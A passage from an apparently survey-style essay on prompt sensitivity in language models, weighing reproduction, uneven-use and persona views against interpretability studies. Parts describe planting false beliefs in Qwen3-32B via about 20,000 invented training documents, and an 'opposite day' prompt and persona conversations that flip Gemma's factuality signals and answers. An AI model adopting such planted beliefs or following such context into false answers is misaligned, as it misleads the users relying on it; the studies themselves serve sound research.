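In the invented example, f for "Canberra" is 0.9 after one wording and 0.4 after the other, so the model's probability for "Canberra" should differ by about 50 points. If people write the same thing after both wordings, the model's answer shouldn't change. Other results in either case would count against the view. The large swings in accuracy after trivial formatting changes already seem to count against it, because writers who use a colon presumably know as much as writers who use a dash. But scoring problems caused some of those swings, and post-training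 also moves models' probabilities away from the frequencies in text.

If the shifts did match, that would support distribution matching, but it would not rule out the third view. A model that represents who is probably writing would also answer as a careless travel writer would when the question uses phrases typical of such writers.

*Errors depend on the wording of the question rather than the fact in question.* If a model represents Australia incorrectly, it should get the capital wrong however the question is worded. A model that instead retrieves text should fail on some wordings and succeed on others, and failure on one wording should be a poor predictor of failure on the rest.

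The tests on SimpleQuestions are evidence against that last prediction, taken literally. Qwen3-8B answered 21% of the paraphrases correctly. If success on one paraphrase had no connection with success on another, then even with only five paraphrases per question, the model would have been right at least once on 69% of the questions (1 − 0.79⁵) and right every time on almost none. It was actually right at least once on 38% and every time on 6%, so its successes clustered on particular facts.

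A defender of this view can reply that the training text states some facts in dozens of wordings and others in none, so a model that only retrieves text would show the same clusters. That is fair, but it limits the view's prediction to facts that the training text covers about equally well.

### How much models copy

The memorized books are exceptions. On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of the passages that researchers sampled from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books. The researchers examined 200 books more closely, and for most of them they could recover less than 2% of the text from the same model. Ahmed and colleagues tested commercial models on eleven books still under copyright, and most of their experiments recovered 10% or less of the text.

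These figures measure how much of a book a model can repeat, not how much of its everyday output is repetition. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) examines everyday output by comparing replies to ordinary requests with text on the public web. A small number of replies matched existing text far more than the rest did. In the most extreme cases nearly 100% of a reply matched, often because the model had combined snippets from several sources, which comes close to literal stitching. Overlap alone doesn't prove copying, since people also reuse stock phrases, so the researchers compared the models with human writers on the same tasks.

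A model's size also limits how much text it can store. In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, notes that Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text came to somewhere between 4 and 15 terabytes. If it stored only plain text, the model could hold between 1% and 3.5% of that. Ordinary compression would raise that share several times over, but still leave it far short of the whole. Gilestro concludes that the model cannot be one giant look-up table, though it can still memorize particular passages, and that compression does not prove understanding, since programs like gzip compress files without comprehending anything.

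This evidence rules out verbatim reproduction as a general account of how models answer questions. It does not rule out distribution matching, or the process Bender, Gebru and colleagues originally described, in which models stitch together short, familiar pieces of text.

### The charge that mimicry arguments cannot fail

Gilestro mainly criticises the way some sceptics argue. They start out convinced that a certain kind of thing cannot be intelligent, so when it does something that would count as intelligent in a person, they call it imitation. Gilestro calls this the mimicry trap and finds it in the study of animals too. When New Caledonian crows made hooked tools, sceptics attributed this first to instinct and then to conditioning.

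Part of the objection is mathematical. Let E be some hidden ingredient, such as "real understanding", that intelligent beings supposedly have and language models lack. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds of E like this:

P(E | evidence) / P(not E | evidence) = [P(evidence | E) / P(evidence | not E)] × [P(E) / P(not E)]

If E makes no difference to anything a system does, or to anything researchers find inside it, the first bracket on the right equals 1, and the odds stay the same whatever happens. To avoid this, Gilestro asks sceptics to name in advance a test that would change their minds. Researchers must be able to run the test, and passing it must also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal.

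This objection applies to people who treat every right answer as imitation and every inconsistent one as proof of imitation, but not to the reproduction view as stated here. A store of text looked up by its surface wording is an ordinary mechanism, and the three predictions show how the evidence would look different if models worked this way.

Gilestro also makes a stronger case against the reproduction view, concluding that the evidence is "incompatible with crude mimicry accounts". He cites networks that learned from lists of moves in a board game and tracked the position on the board, and small networks that do arithmetic with an algorithm instead of remembered answers. These findings are evidence against the idea that word co-occurrence explains everything a model does, but not against distribution matching, because tracking the board may be how a network gets its predictions to match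 the distribution.

His conclusion has limits that matter for prompt sensitivity. His strongest claims concern complete systems with tools, memory and feedback. He applies very few of them to base models, which should match the distribution of text most closely. He also calls the parrot description reasonable for BERT and GPT-2, but objects to applying it to current systems.

He also accepts that the evidence does not rule out all scepticism. A sceptic can grant that a model has internal structure but deny that its symbols are connected to the world, since it has never perceived or acted on anything. A sceptic can also hold that the model simulates conversation without taking part in it. But neither position explains why rewording changes answers, because a model whose symbols had no connection to the world could still be perfectly consistent.

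### Proofs that nobody had written

Open problems in mathematics offer a cleaner test, because the training text should not contain their solutions. Gilestro describes an agent, built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, that researchers ran on 700 open conjectures from a database of Paul Erdős's problems. Mathematicians verified its apparently new solutions to five problems, one of which is also written in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. The researchers checked the system's reasoning for signs that it had used an existing solution without acknowledging it.

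On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems in seventeen branches of mathematics. One or two of the solutions might turn up in forgotten papers, but it is hard to believe that hundreds would.

Haphazard stitching does badly here too, because one false step ruins a proof. If each step in a 200-step argument independently had a 95% chance of being right, the whole argument would be right about once in 28,000 attempts (0.95²⁰⁰). A system that made enough attempts and could check them might still succeed, but much of its success would then depend on the checking, and checking a proof involves more than continuing familiar text.

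In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton (2026) call the October release "industrial pollution" of mathematics. They hold that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge only after people have read, criticized and absorbed it, and that a flood of dense manuscripts will use up the limited attention available for this. They also regard solving a problem as a mechanical act that can be separated from understanding it. Their argument concerns what the mathematical community gains from a proof, and gives no reason to think that the models copied one.

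So verbatim reproduction cannot explain the new proofs themselves, though the model may well have learned the individual techniques from its training data, as mathematicians learn techniques from reading. Distribution matching remains possible, but it explains almost nothing here. If no one has written the solution to a problem, there is no frequency for the model to match, and saying that it continues the text as a mathematician would doesn't explain how it finds the right continuation.

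None of the proofs shows how a model responds to a reworded question. A model could prove a new theorem and still answer "Yes" to both questions about the small claims case because of how each was phrased. The mathematical results are strong evidence that models do more than reproduce text, but reproduction could still explain particular answers, most plausibly where a stock phrase in the prompt has a stock reply.

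## Second view: one stored representation, used unevenly

A model that has stored a fact once can still give different answers about it, because the other parts of the model that find the fact and turn it into a reply may work more reliably for some wordings than for others. On this second view, both questions about Australia's capital lead the model to the same information about Canberra, but only one makes it use that information strongly enough to answer "Canberra" instead of "Sydney". The extra 0.2 in the toy example would then reflect how strongly the model uses that information, not a separate store of travel writing.

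This view is about what happens inside a model, so the best evidence for it comes from experiments on the model's internals. If the view is right, the model should use many of the same components for differently worded prompts, and those components should be weaker in the runs that fail.

### Attention heads that name the task

Yang and colleagues, who also ran the patching experiment on capital cities described earlier, make the most detailed case for this view. They compared instruction prompts, which state the task ("The capital city of Japan is"), with example prompts, which only illustrate it ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). Results vary a lot both within and between these styles. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B for the opposites of one set of words, its accuracy differed by a factor of four from prompt to prompt.

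They used a method called the logit lens to find out what individual attention heads contribute. It applies the scoring step that normally follows the last layer to the output of one component in the middle of the model, and lists the words that score highest.

For some heads, the top words described the task. On both prompts about Japan, one head's top words were forms of "city" and "town", including the Chinese word for "city". On a prompt about which company produces the Mini E, the same head's top words were "companies" and "firms". When the task was to give an opposite, other heads' top words included "opposite" and "reverse". Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. They counted a head as one on a given prompt if at least one of its ten top words was on a list of terms describing the task, and for a style of prompt if this happened on at least 10% of the prompts in that style.

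The top words for retrieval heads, by contrast, are possible answers. For "Japan", these can include "Tokyo", "Japanese" and "kimonos". Yang and colleagues propose that the lexical task heads narrow the choice, so that a prompt about capitals brings out "Tokyo" rather than "kimonos".

On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same in both prompt styles, counting only prompts that the model answered correctly. An instruction and a list of examples have few words in common, so this much sharing is hard to explain if the model stores text with a separate entry for each wording. But the qualifying threshold was low, so a head could count as shared while contributing very little to the answer.

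The patching experiment tested the heads' contribution directly: activity copied from them recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Activity from example prompts and from five differently worded instructions had similar effects. This comparison is the closest the study comes to ordinary paraphrasing, and it suggests that these heads carry much the same signal whichever wording activates them.

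### Why some prompts fail

Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the shared heads than failing prompts did, and activated them more strongly. Adding examples to a prompt also strengthened the heads' activation. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of active heads or the strength of their output.

Yang and colleagues tested for causation by taking prompts that the model had answered wrongly and replacing the activity of the lexical task heads with the average from successful prompts, multiplied by a constant. The model then answered some of the failed prompts correctly. More retrieval heads also favoured the right answer, and did so more strongly. Because the inserted activity was averaged over many prompts, it represented the task but no particular answer. The answers must have come from information the model already had but had not used.

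Still, a repair of this kind shows that a stronger signal is enough to fix a prompt, but not that a weak signal caused the failure. A stronger signal might also overcome some other problem. The strength also has to be set carefully. In a programming test, a moderate boost to the heads for Python made the model write Python instead of JavaScript 90% of the time, while too large a boost made it repeat the word "Python".

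Other failures seem to involve a competing task. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America". The researchers wanted the car's maker, Dodge, but "North Korea" in the second example could be read as either the missile's maker or its country. Prompts like this activated the heads for a product's country more strongly and the heads for its producer more weakly. The prompt has two readings, and the model partly followed the unintended one. This differs from using one representation with varying strength, and it fits the third view at least as well.

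The tasks were also very simple. Most of the 17 can be described in one word, such as "capital" or "opposite", and the method can find only heads whose output translates into such words. When a task combined two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where a park lies, activating the heads recovered 12% to 50% of performance. The two styles of prompt also rely partly on different mechanisms. Earlier research found another kind of task representation, called a function vector, that comes mostly from different heads in each style. Many failed prompts still failed however much the heads were boosted, and Yang and colleagues accept that shared heads cannot fully explain prompt sensitivity. Their results don't explain why a particular rewording of, say, a legal question would weaken the signal.

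### The same concepts in different languages

Translation is the most thorough kind of rewording because it can change every word of a question. Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and tracked its features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers extract with a separate tool and can often match to a concept. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages. They activated a feature for largeness, which later steps turned into a word in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

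Other researchers have found similar sharing in other models. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports features for grammatical concepts that Llama-3-8B and Aya-3-8B use across very different languages, and *The Same but Different* reports evidence of a single circuit that handles the same grammatical process in English and Chinese. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages. Their paper, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, reports highly similar features across languages, with language-specific steps in the later layers. This roughly fits the second view, in which a shared representation comes first and a separate readout follows.

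The sharing is only partial, and it depends on context. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, measured the overlap between an English text and its French translation as

overlap = features active in both / features active in either

The overlap grew as the texts got longer. The last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs overlapped more than the first sentences did, while in unrelated paragraphs the last sentences overlapped less. This is evidence against the growth being an artifact, for instance of features that track position in a text rather than its meaning. Jermyn and Gurnee think the model builds up a fuller representation as it processes more text, but ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. If the same holds for paraphrases within one language, a model would be least consistent on short questions with no context, though they did not test this.

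*Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes something very close to uneven use in questions that require a chain of several facts. A shared set of attention heads handled the chain, but in languages with less training text these heads failed to pass the information to the right place. Further training of only those heads improved performance significantly. The reproduction view also predicts worse answers in languages with less text, but it doesn't predict that adjusting a few shared heads would help.

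### Answers ranked first but never produced

If a model stores more than it expresses, researchers should be able to measure the difference. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, start from a definition of knowledge that doesn't depend on any single reply. They collect correct and incorrect answers to a question, give each a score using information from the model, and compare every correct answer with every incorrect one:

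K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all correct–incorrect pairs

A full measurement is defined as the average of K over every wording of the question. A K of 1 means every correct answer outranks every incorrect one.

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can use its hidden activity. For the internal score, the researchers trained a probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In one example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

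| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. K is 3/8 when the answers are ranked by the probability of producing them, because "Volvo" ranks above three of the incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none. K is 8/8 when the probe scores the answers, although "Volvo" scores only slightly higher than "BMW Group".

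Gekhman and colleagues did this for about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models, used another language model to mark them, and added the correct answer to the list if the model had never produced it. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap varied widely between models, from 57% for Gemma to only 14% for Llama.

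On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Luck could explain only some of these cases. The models produced only wrong answers on 56% of the questions. If each of those questions had 20 different wrong answers (an invented figure), a random ranking would put the correct answer first on 2.7% of all questions (0.56 × 1/21).

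The researchers trained the probe on answers labelled right or wrong, but kept the test facts out of its training. It could therefore learn from the labels only what correct answers look like inside the model, not the test facts themselves. The correct answers in the training set were also ones the model gave under greedy decoding. If the probe had only learned to recognize likely answers, it would have given low ranks to answers the model never produced.

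The main weakness of Gekhman and colleagues' experiment for understanding prompt sensitivity is that it used only one wording per question, although their definition covers paraphrases. They didn't test more wordings because sampling and marking 1,000 answers per question already took a lot of resources. The experiment shows that information can be present in a model without reaching its answer, but it doesn't show whether the same information is present under every wording.

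One of the external scores came from showing the model a candidate answer and asking whether it was correct. This score did better than the other external scores in every test, and in the Volvo example it gave a K of 5/8. This suggests that asking about the same fact in a different way drew out information that the original question did not.

Some models also have internal features that can stop them from answering. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that push it toward saying it can't answer. They seem to be active by default when a user addresses the assistant, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. When the researchers weakened the "known answer" features for a question about which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model sometimes replied with a word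 suggesting uncertainty instead of "Basketball". A wording that made a familiar name harder to recognize might have the same effect, which could explain some of the switches between answering and declining on SimpleQA. However, the researchers had to change the features far more than the features normally vary, and took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### One internal value, several answers

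Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, compares actual rewordings. The task was to count how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Venkatesh then phrased the instruction in four other ways and used the logit lens to read off the number that the model's activity favoured just before layer 26 of 28, the layer that settles on the wrong answer:

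| Wording of the instruction | Number favoured before layer 26 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original ("Count the number of times...") | 10 | 14 |
| "How many" question | 10 | 10 |
| List placed first | 8 | 8 |
| "Tally" instruction | 8 | 10 |
| Simplified instruction | 8 | 8 |

The first two rows match what the second view predicts, because the same internal value led to a right answer under one wording and a wrong answer under another. In the "tally" row, a wrong internal value was followed by the right answer, which is harder to explain as a correct count that the model failed to use.

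Venkatesh argues that the model has the correct count all along and that a late component overwrites it. In support, a probe recovered the number of apples almost perfectly from the early and middle layers. But in the prompts used to train the probe, every extra apple made the prompt one token longer, so the probe may have measured prompt length. The logit lens values don't track the count well either, since the value before layer 26 was still 10 when the list contained 11 or 12 apples.

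Replacing the late component's output with its average from a different counting task changed the answer from 14 to 11, which is closer but still wrong. Putting commas between the apples corrected the answer in this model, but not in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. The wording results come from one small model with one prompt per wording, so they illustrate how an answer can differ from an internal value but are weak evidence of how often this happens.

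In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays and collected 158 cases in which a paraphrase reversed the answer of MedGemma 4B. One feature in the model's 17th layer, which responded to how formal the question was, often changed sharply between the two wordings. Its value was 342 for "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" and 68 for "Any evidence of X here?" When the value was high, the model was less likely to say yes.

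The researchers then removed only the change in this feature, leaving the rest of the paraphrase as it was. On average, this undid 45% of the shift in the model's preference between "yes" and "no", and it restored the original answer in 23 of the 158 cases (15%). Holding the feature at zero for all questions reduced the share of reversed answers from 15.6% to 10.8%, but also lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Holding a random feature at zero had no effect.

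The most natural reading is that the model detects the same thing in the X-ray both times but applies a higher standard of evidence when the question sounds formal. This resembles a response-form effect, in which the answer can change while the stance stays the same. But a feature for formality is also a representation of the situation, so it would fit the third view too. Most of the flips also remained after the removal, and the researchers examined only one layer of one model.

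Their other tests suggest that consistent answers are not reliable evidence of a good representation. On questions about whether a finding was present, the larger MedGemma-27B changed its answers about half as often as the 4B model. But when a blank image replaced the X-ray, it gave the same answer on 85% of the questions, compared with 66% for the smaller model. Some of its consistency evidently came from making little use of the image.

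### Evidence that paraphrases drift apart

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, found that a model's activity for two wordings of the same question grows further apart as the model works through them. One might expect it to become more similar if both wordings reach the same representation. Liu and Chu gave 11 models, with up to 4 billion parameters, the same questions in 12 prompt templates and compared the models' activity layer by layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between two versions of a question rose from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last.

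Their argument for why this matters is mathematical. For small differences, the effect of a rewording on an answer's log probability has a ceiling:

difference in log P(answer) ≤ sensitivity to changes in activity × distance between the two patterns of activity

The first factor fell across the layers, but the distance grew enough to keep the ceiling high. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier that moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models do not group prompts with the same meaning and must learn each one separately. That would weaken the second view and bring it close to the first.

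The distances do not establish this, because Liu and Chu report no correction for the overall growth of activity. The numbers in a language model's activity usually get larger from layer to layer, and this increases distances even if the patterns stay equally similar. For two patterns of equal length,

distance = 2 × length × sin(angle / 2)

Two patterns 30 degrees apart are separated by a distance of about 5 if each has a length of 10, and about 72 if each has a length of 140. Liu and Chu rescaled every pattern to the same length before measuring distances in the image classifier, but not in the other kind of network. The contrast between the two may come partly or wholly from that difference in method.

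Another problem is that some templates end with "Answer:" and others stop after the last option. After "Answer:", a model should be about to write a letter, but after the last option it could reasonably begin a sentence. Its activity at the end of the prompt should therefore differ, even if it represents the question in exactly the same way. This may also help explain why, in most of the models, the template accounted for more of the variation in next-token scores than the question did.

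Liu and Chu also replaced the model's activity for one prompt with its activity for the other partway through the model, then let the remaining layers run as usual. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log probability of the correct answer originally differed by an average of 2.49 between the two prompts, which means one wording made the answer about 12 times as likely as the other. The difference fell to 1.66 when they made the replacement a quarter of the way through the model, 1.06 halfway through and 0.73 three-quarters of the way through. All 11 models showed the same pattern.

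This confirms that differences in activity cause differences in answers, which is expected, since copying activity from one run into the other makes the two runs more alike. The experiment can't separate a change in what the model represents from a change in how strongly it uses the representation, because it overwrites both at once. Yang and colleagues' patching is more informative here because it altered a few identified heads and compared the result with activity from a related task.

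Even with a corrected distance, two prompts could be far apart and still share the representation that matters for the answer. The distance adds up differences over thousands of numbers, most of which may have nothing to do with the answer. One finding does favour Liu and Chu's interpretation. In most cases, typing errors changed the model's activity more than stray spaces and punctuation did, and those changed it more than paraphrases did. So a model's activity depends a good deal on the exact tokens in a prompt, including some that don't affect its meaning.

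### What a probe shows about use

A small part of a model's activity can be enough to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models correct and incorrect answers to questions about common misconceptions and trained probes on the models' activity to tell them apart. A probe ranked a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 80% to 97% of the time, depending on the model. The probes worked best with two to eight dimensions (independent directions in the model's activity) out of at least 768. Within those dimensions, classifying an answer by whether it lay closer to the average correct answer or the average incorrect one worked about as well as using a trained probe.

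The signal also remained when answers were reworded. Cho and colleagues tested a probe on paraphrased answers it had not seen, and its ranking was right about 93% of the time. They did not paraphrase the questions, so this is only part of what the second view requires.

To test whether the models use this signal, Cho and colleagues also changed the activity. When they pushed Qwen2-7B's activity in the direction of correctness while it answered, its error rate fell from 56% to 52%, and pushing the other way raised it to 61%. Random pushes had almost no effect. The model seems to use this direction, but the nine-point difference between the two pushes leaves most of its errors unexplained.

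In another test they erased the direction, and their probes could then no longer distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. This shows that the probes depended on the direction, but not that the model uses it, since the model might have kept answering exactly as before.

A probe that works on one kind of question can also fail on another. Probes trained only on the misconceptions ranked answers from three other sets of questions barely better than chance on average, and worse than chance in one model. When Cho and colleagues trained them on several sets together, the larger models' probes ranked answers correctly 73% to 91% of the time. The models had the information for each set but represented it in different directions. Other researchers have found truth-related patterns that reverse during a conversation. A probe's failure is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the information,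 and even when a probe succeeds, the model may store the information in a different form for other questions.

The most direct test of the second view would combine methods that these researchers used separately. An experimenter would train a probe on one wording of each question, then apply it to paraphrases that the model gets wrong. If the probe still ranked the correct answer first, the information would have survived the rewording. The experimenter could then strengthen that information in the failing runs, and strengthen unrelated activity as a control, to test whether the model had been using too little of it.

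## Third view: the wording changes what the model represents

On the third view, a language model uses the wording of a prompt to represent who is speaking and what kind of text this is, and then gives the answer that fits. For example, someone who writes "This is not a courts question, correct?" probably thinks they already know the answer, and the usual reply to a question like that is probably "Yes". Rewording the question can change how the model represents the situation, and therefore its answer, even if its information about the courts stays the same.

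On the third view, a changed answer may not be a failure, at least by the standard of pretraining, because different speakers write different things. It is a failure if the model has stored a fact but uses it inconsistently.

### The perfect predictor

The main argument for this view starts from pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting the next word whether or not the sentence is true. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus concludes that this training makes a model realistic rather than correct, and that being realistic includes predicting people's mistakes.

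Now imagine a predictor that knows every fact about the world and everything about how people write. It meets the question of whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, once in a textbook and once on a conspiracy forum. Textbooks call the landing real. Suppose that 80% of the forum's members would answer "staged" and 20% would answer "real". In pretraining, the penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the predictor gives "staged" a probability of 80% on the forum, its average penalty there is

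−(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.50

If it sticks to the truth and gives "staged" only 1%, its average penalty is

−(0.8 × ln 0.01 + 0.2 × ln 0.99) = 3.69

The predictor therefore does best if it predicts "real" in the textbook and usually predicts "staged" on the forum, even though it has the correct information both times. More information about the Moon landing would not make its answers agree.

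Most prompts identify the speaker less clearly, so a good predictor has to weigh several possibilities:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over speakers of P(speaker | prompt) × P(answer | speaker, question)

Suppose careful writers name Canberra as Australia's capital 98% of the time and careless ones 30% of the time. If a formal wording makes it 90% likely that the writer is careful, the predictor gives "Canberra" a probability of 91% (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.30). If a chatty wording makes it only 20% likely, the probability falls to 44%, even though the predictor has the same information about Australia in both cases.

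This argument implies that the same behaviour can both mirror the training text and come from a world model. The two Moon answers mirror the text in the sense of distribution matching, since they reproduce a real difference between textbooks and forums. But the predictor also has to give good answers to questions that no textbook or forum has discussed. To do that, it needs to represent what each kind of speaker believes, and for the textbook it needs the facts as well.

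The argument has two limits. First, it describes an ideal predictor, so it shows that inconsistent answers are compatible with complete knowledge, but not that any real model has such knowledge or represents speakers. A table with separate entries for textbook phrases and forum phrases could give the same two answers about the Moon. Second, the argument applies only when the wording is evidence about the speaker or the situation. Much the same people ask "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?" in similar circumstances, so a perfect predictor would answer them almost identically, and a real model that answers them differently is making a mistake even when judged only on prediction.

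### From authors to personas

A small experiment in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) shows that a model can learn to represent speakers without any labels for them. Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 generated articles, each listing ten statements that its author believed.

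Many of the articles were consistent even though the encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself, and the model learned this pattern. Of the articles it wrote, 31% fit an A-type author, 33% fit a B-type author, and the rest fit only an O-type author. A probe on the model's activity at the fifth token identified the type of author 98% of the time in new articles. When Andreas set the model's starting activity to its average on A-type articles, 89% of what it wrote was A-type, so the model's activity contained information about the author that affected what it wrote.

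It makes little sense to ask what this model believes, because the answer depends on whose text it is continuing. Andreas argues that the same is true of models trained on text by people who disagree, because beliefs belong to the speakers a model represents in a given context, not to the model as a whole.

Andreas also gives an example from GPT-3 in which a character called Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat predicted both would fall at the same rate. When it described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat predicted the ball would land first, then added that this was incorrect and explained why. Pat's answer changed with the description, but the model gave the right physics both times.

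A larger test used the TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions. With a standard prompt, the model answered about 38% of them truthfully. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither prompt had any information about the test questions. But the Professor Smith prompt described a wish to answer truthfully, so it changed the instructions as well as the speaker. Both prompts differed from the standard one far more than a paraphrase would.

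*Simulators* turns this idea into a general description of language models. It compares a model to the laws of physics, which govern people and rocks alike without being either. Similarly, a model can produce a speaker with any set of goals or beliefs. The essay also points out that a better predictor can still predict poor reasoners. If so, making models more capable will not by itself stop their answers from depending on the apparent speaker.

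Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe chatbots as playing roles, using the game of twenty questions as an illustration. Someone asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. A human player would choose an object at the start, but the chatbot only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user regenerates its final reply, it may name a different object that also fits. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that, in the same way, a range of characters fits the conversation so far, and each exchange narrows that range. A short question with no context would leave the range wide, so its wording could matter a great deal.

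Shanahan and colleagues offer role play as a way to describe behaviour, and they mainly discuss base models. They don't claim that these characters exist as representations inside the model. The third view is a stronger claim, so it needs evidence from inside models.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training then brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If post-training did this perfectly, the model would answer as the same character however a user worded the question, and this source of prompt sensitivity would mostly disappear.

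*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a test of whether a post-trained model still predicts a character. The experimenters trained Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 invented documents. In one case, the documents said that Qwen3 holds a false belief about the biochemistry of lipoic acid, and they also gave the correct information. A model that merely predicts what Qwen3 would say should repeat the false belief when the prompt calls it Qwen3 and answer correctly when the prompt calls it Claude.

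The model did this to a moderate degree. It repeated false beliefs less often when they could harm the user, such as one about when a toxic gas forms. When the experimenters put the documents in the prompt instead of the training data, the model did not adopt the false beliefs. The experimenters considered the overall result negative because they had thought a much stronger effect was plausible. The model may also have treated "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to act like Qwen3. Predicting a character therefore seems to explain some of this model's answers, but not most.

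### A factuality signal that reverses

The most striking evidence that context changes a model's internal activity comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, a post-trained model from Google. They prepared yes-or-no questions, with "yes" and "no" equally often correct. Some were general, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are subjective experiences.)

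They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its activity as it processed the answer. This let them compare how the model represented the true answer and the false one, whichever it would have chosen itself. They then trained a probe on the general questions to tell true answers from false ones. The probe amounts to a direction in the model's activity, and an answer's score measures how far it lies toward the "factual" end. To summarize the results for a set of questions, they used a margin:

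margin = sum over questions of [score of true answer − score of false answer]

A positive margin means that the true answers score higher overall, and a negative one means that the false answers do. Here is an example with invented scores for one general question and one question about chakras, the centres of spiritual energy in some Indian traditions:

| Question | When asked | True answer | False answer | Margin |
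|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound in a vacuum | Before the conversation | 3.0 | −2.0 | 5.0 |
| Sound in a vacuum | After the conversation | 2.5 | −2.0 | 4.5 |
| Chakras | Before the conversation | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Chakras | After the conversation | −1.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 |

In a first test, a user told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. Two examples of wrong answers followed. Before this exchange, the probe cleanly separated true answers from false ones. Afterwards it scored false answers higher than true ones, even for general science questions that had not come up. A direction that separated ethical from unethical answers also reversed.

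Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. So they trained a new probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, always labelled with the true answers. To succeed, the new probe had to find a signal that stayed the same when the model was told to answer falsely.

The researchers then used this probe on two longer conversations. The first, from earlier research, was about whether the model was conscious. In the second, written by another model, an AI talked about the power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. Gemma hadn't taken part in either conversation, but they put the AI's lines into the prompt as if Gemma had written them.

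The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After opposite day | After consciousness talk | After chakra talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of model it is | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
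| Its consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

People dispute whether language models are conscious, so "accuracy" on those questions only means agreement with the researchers' answers. The chakra questions are a better test because their answers are less ambiguous.

The margin changed in much the same way when the researchers asked Gemma nearly the same questions about consciousness and let it write its own replies, so the reversals did not depend on using someone else's script. When they had Gemma argue both sides of whether it was conscious, its representations soon began to flip back and forth with the side it was arguing. In the chakra conversation, the margin partly recovered when they added an exchange in which the model criticized its earlier replies.

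Stories had much less effect than the conversations. In one test, the user asked for a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the Sun, the model's reply was the story, and the factuality margin hardly changed. A story about a language model of the same name becoming conscious changed it somewhat more. So false claims in the context were not enough to cause a large reversal, and it mattered whether the model appeared to have made the claims itself. However, the researchers tested only two stories, which also differed from the conversations in other ways.

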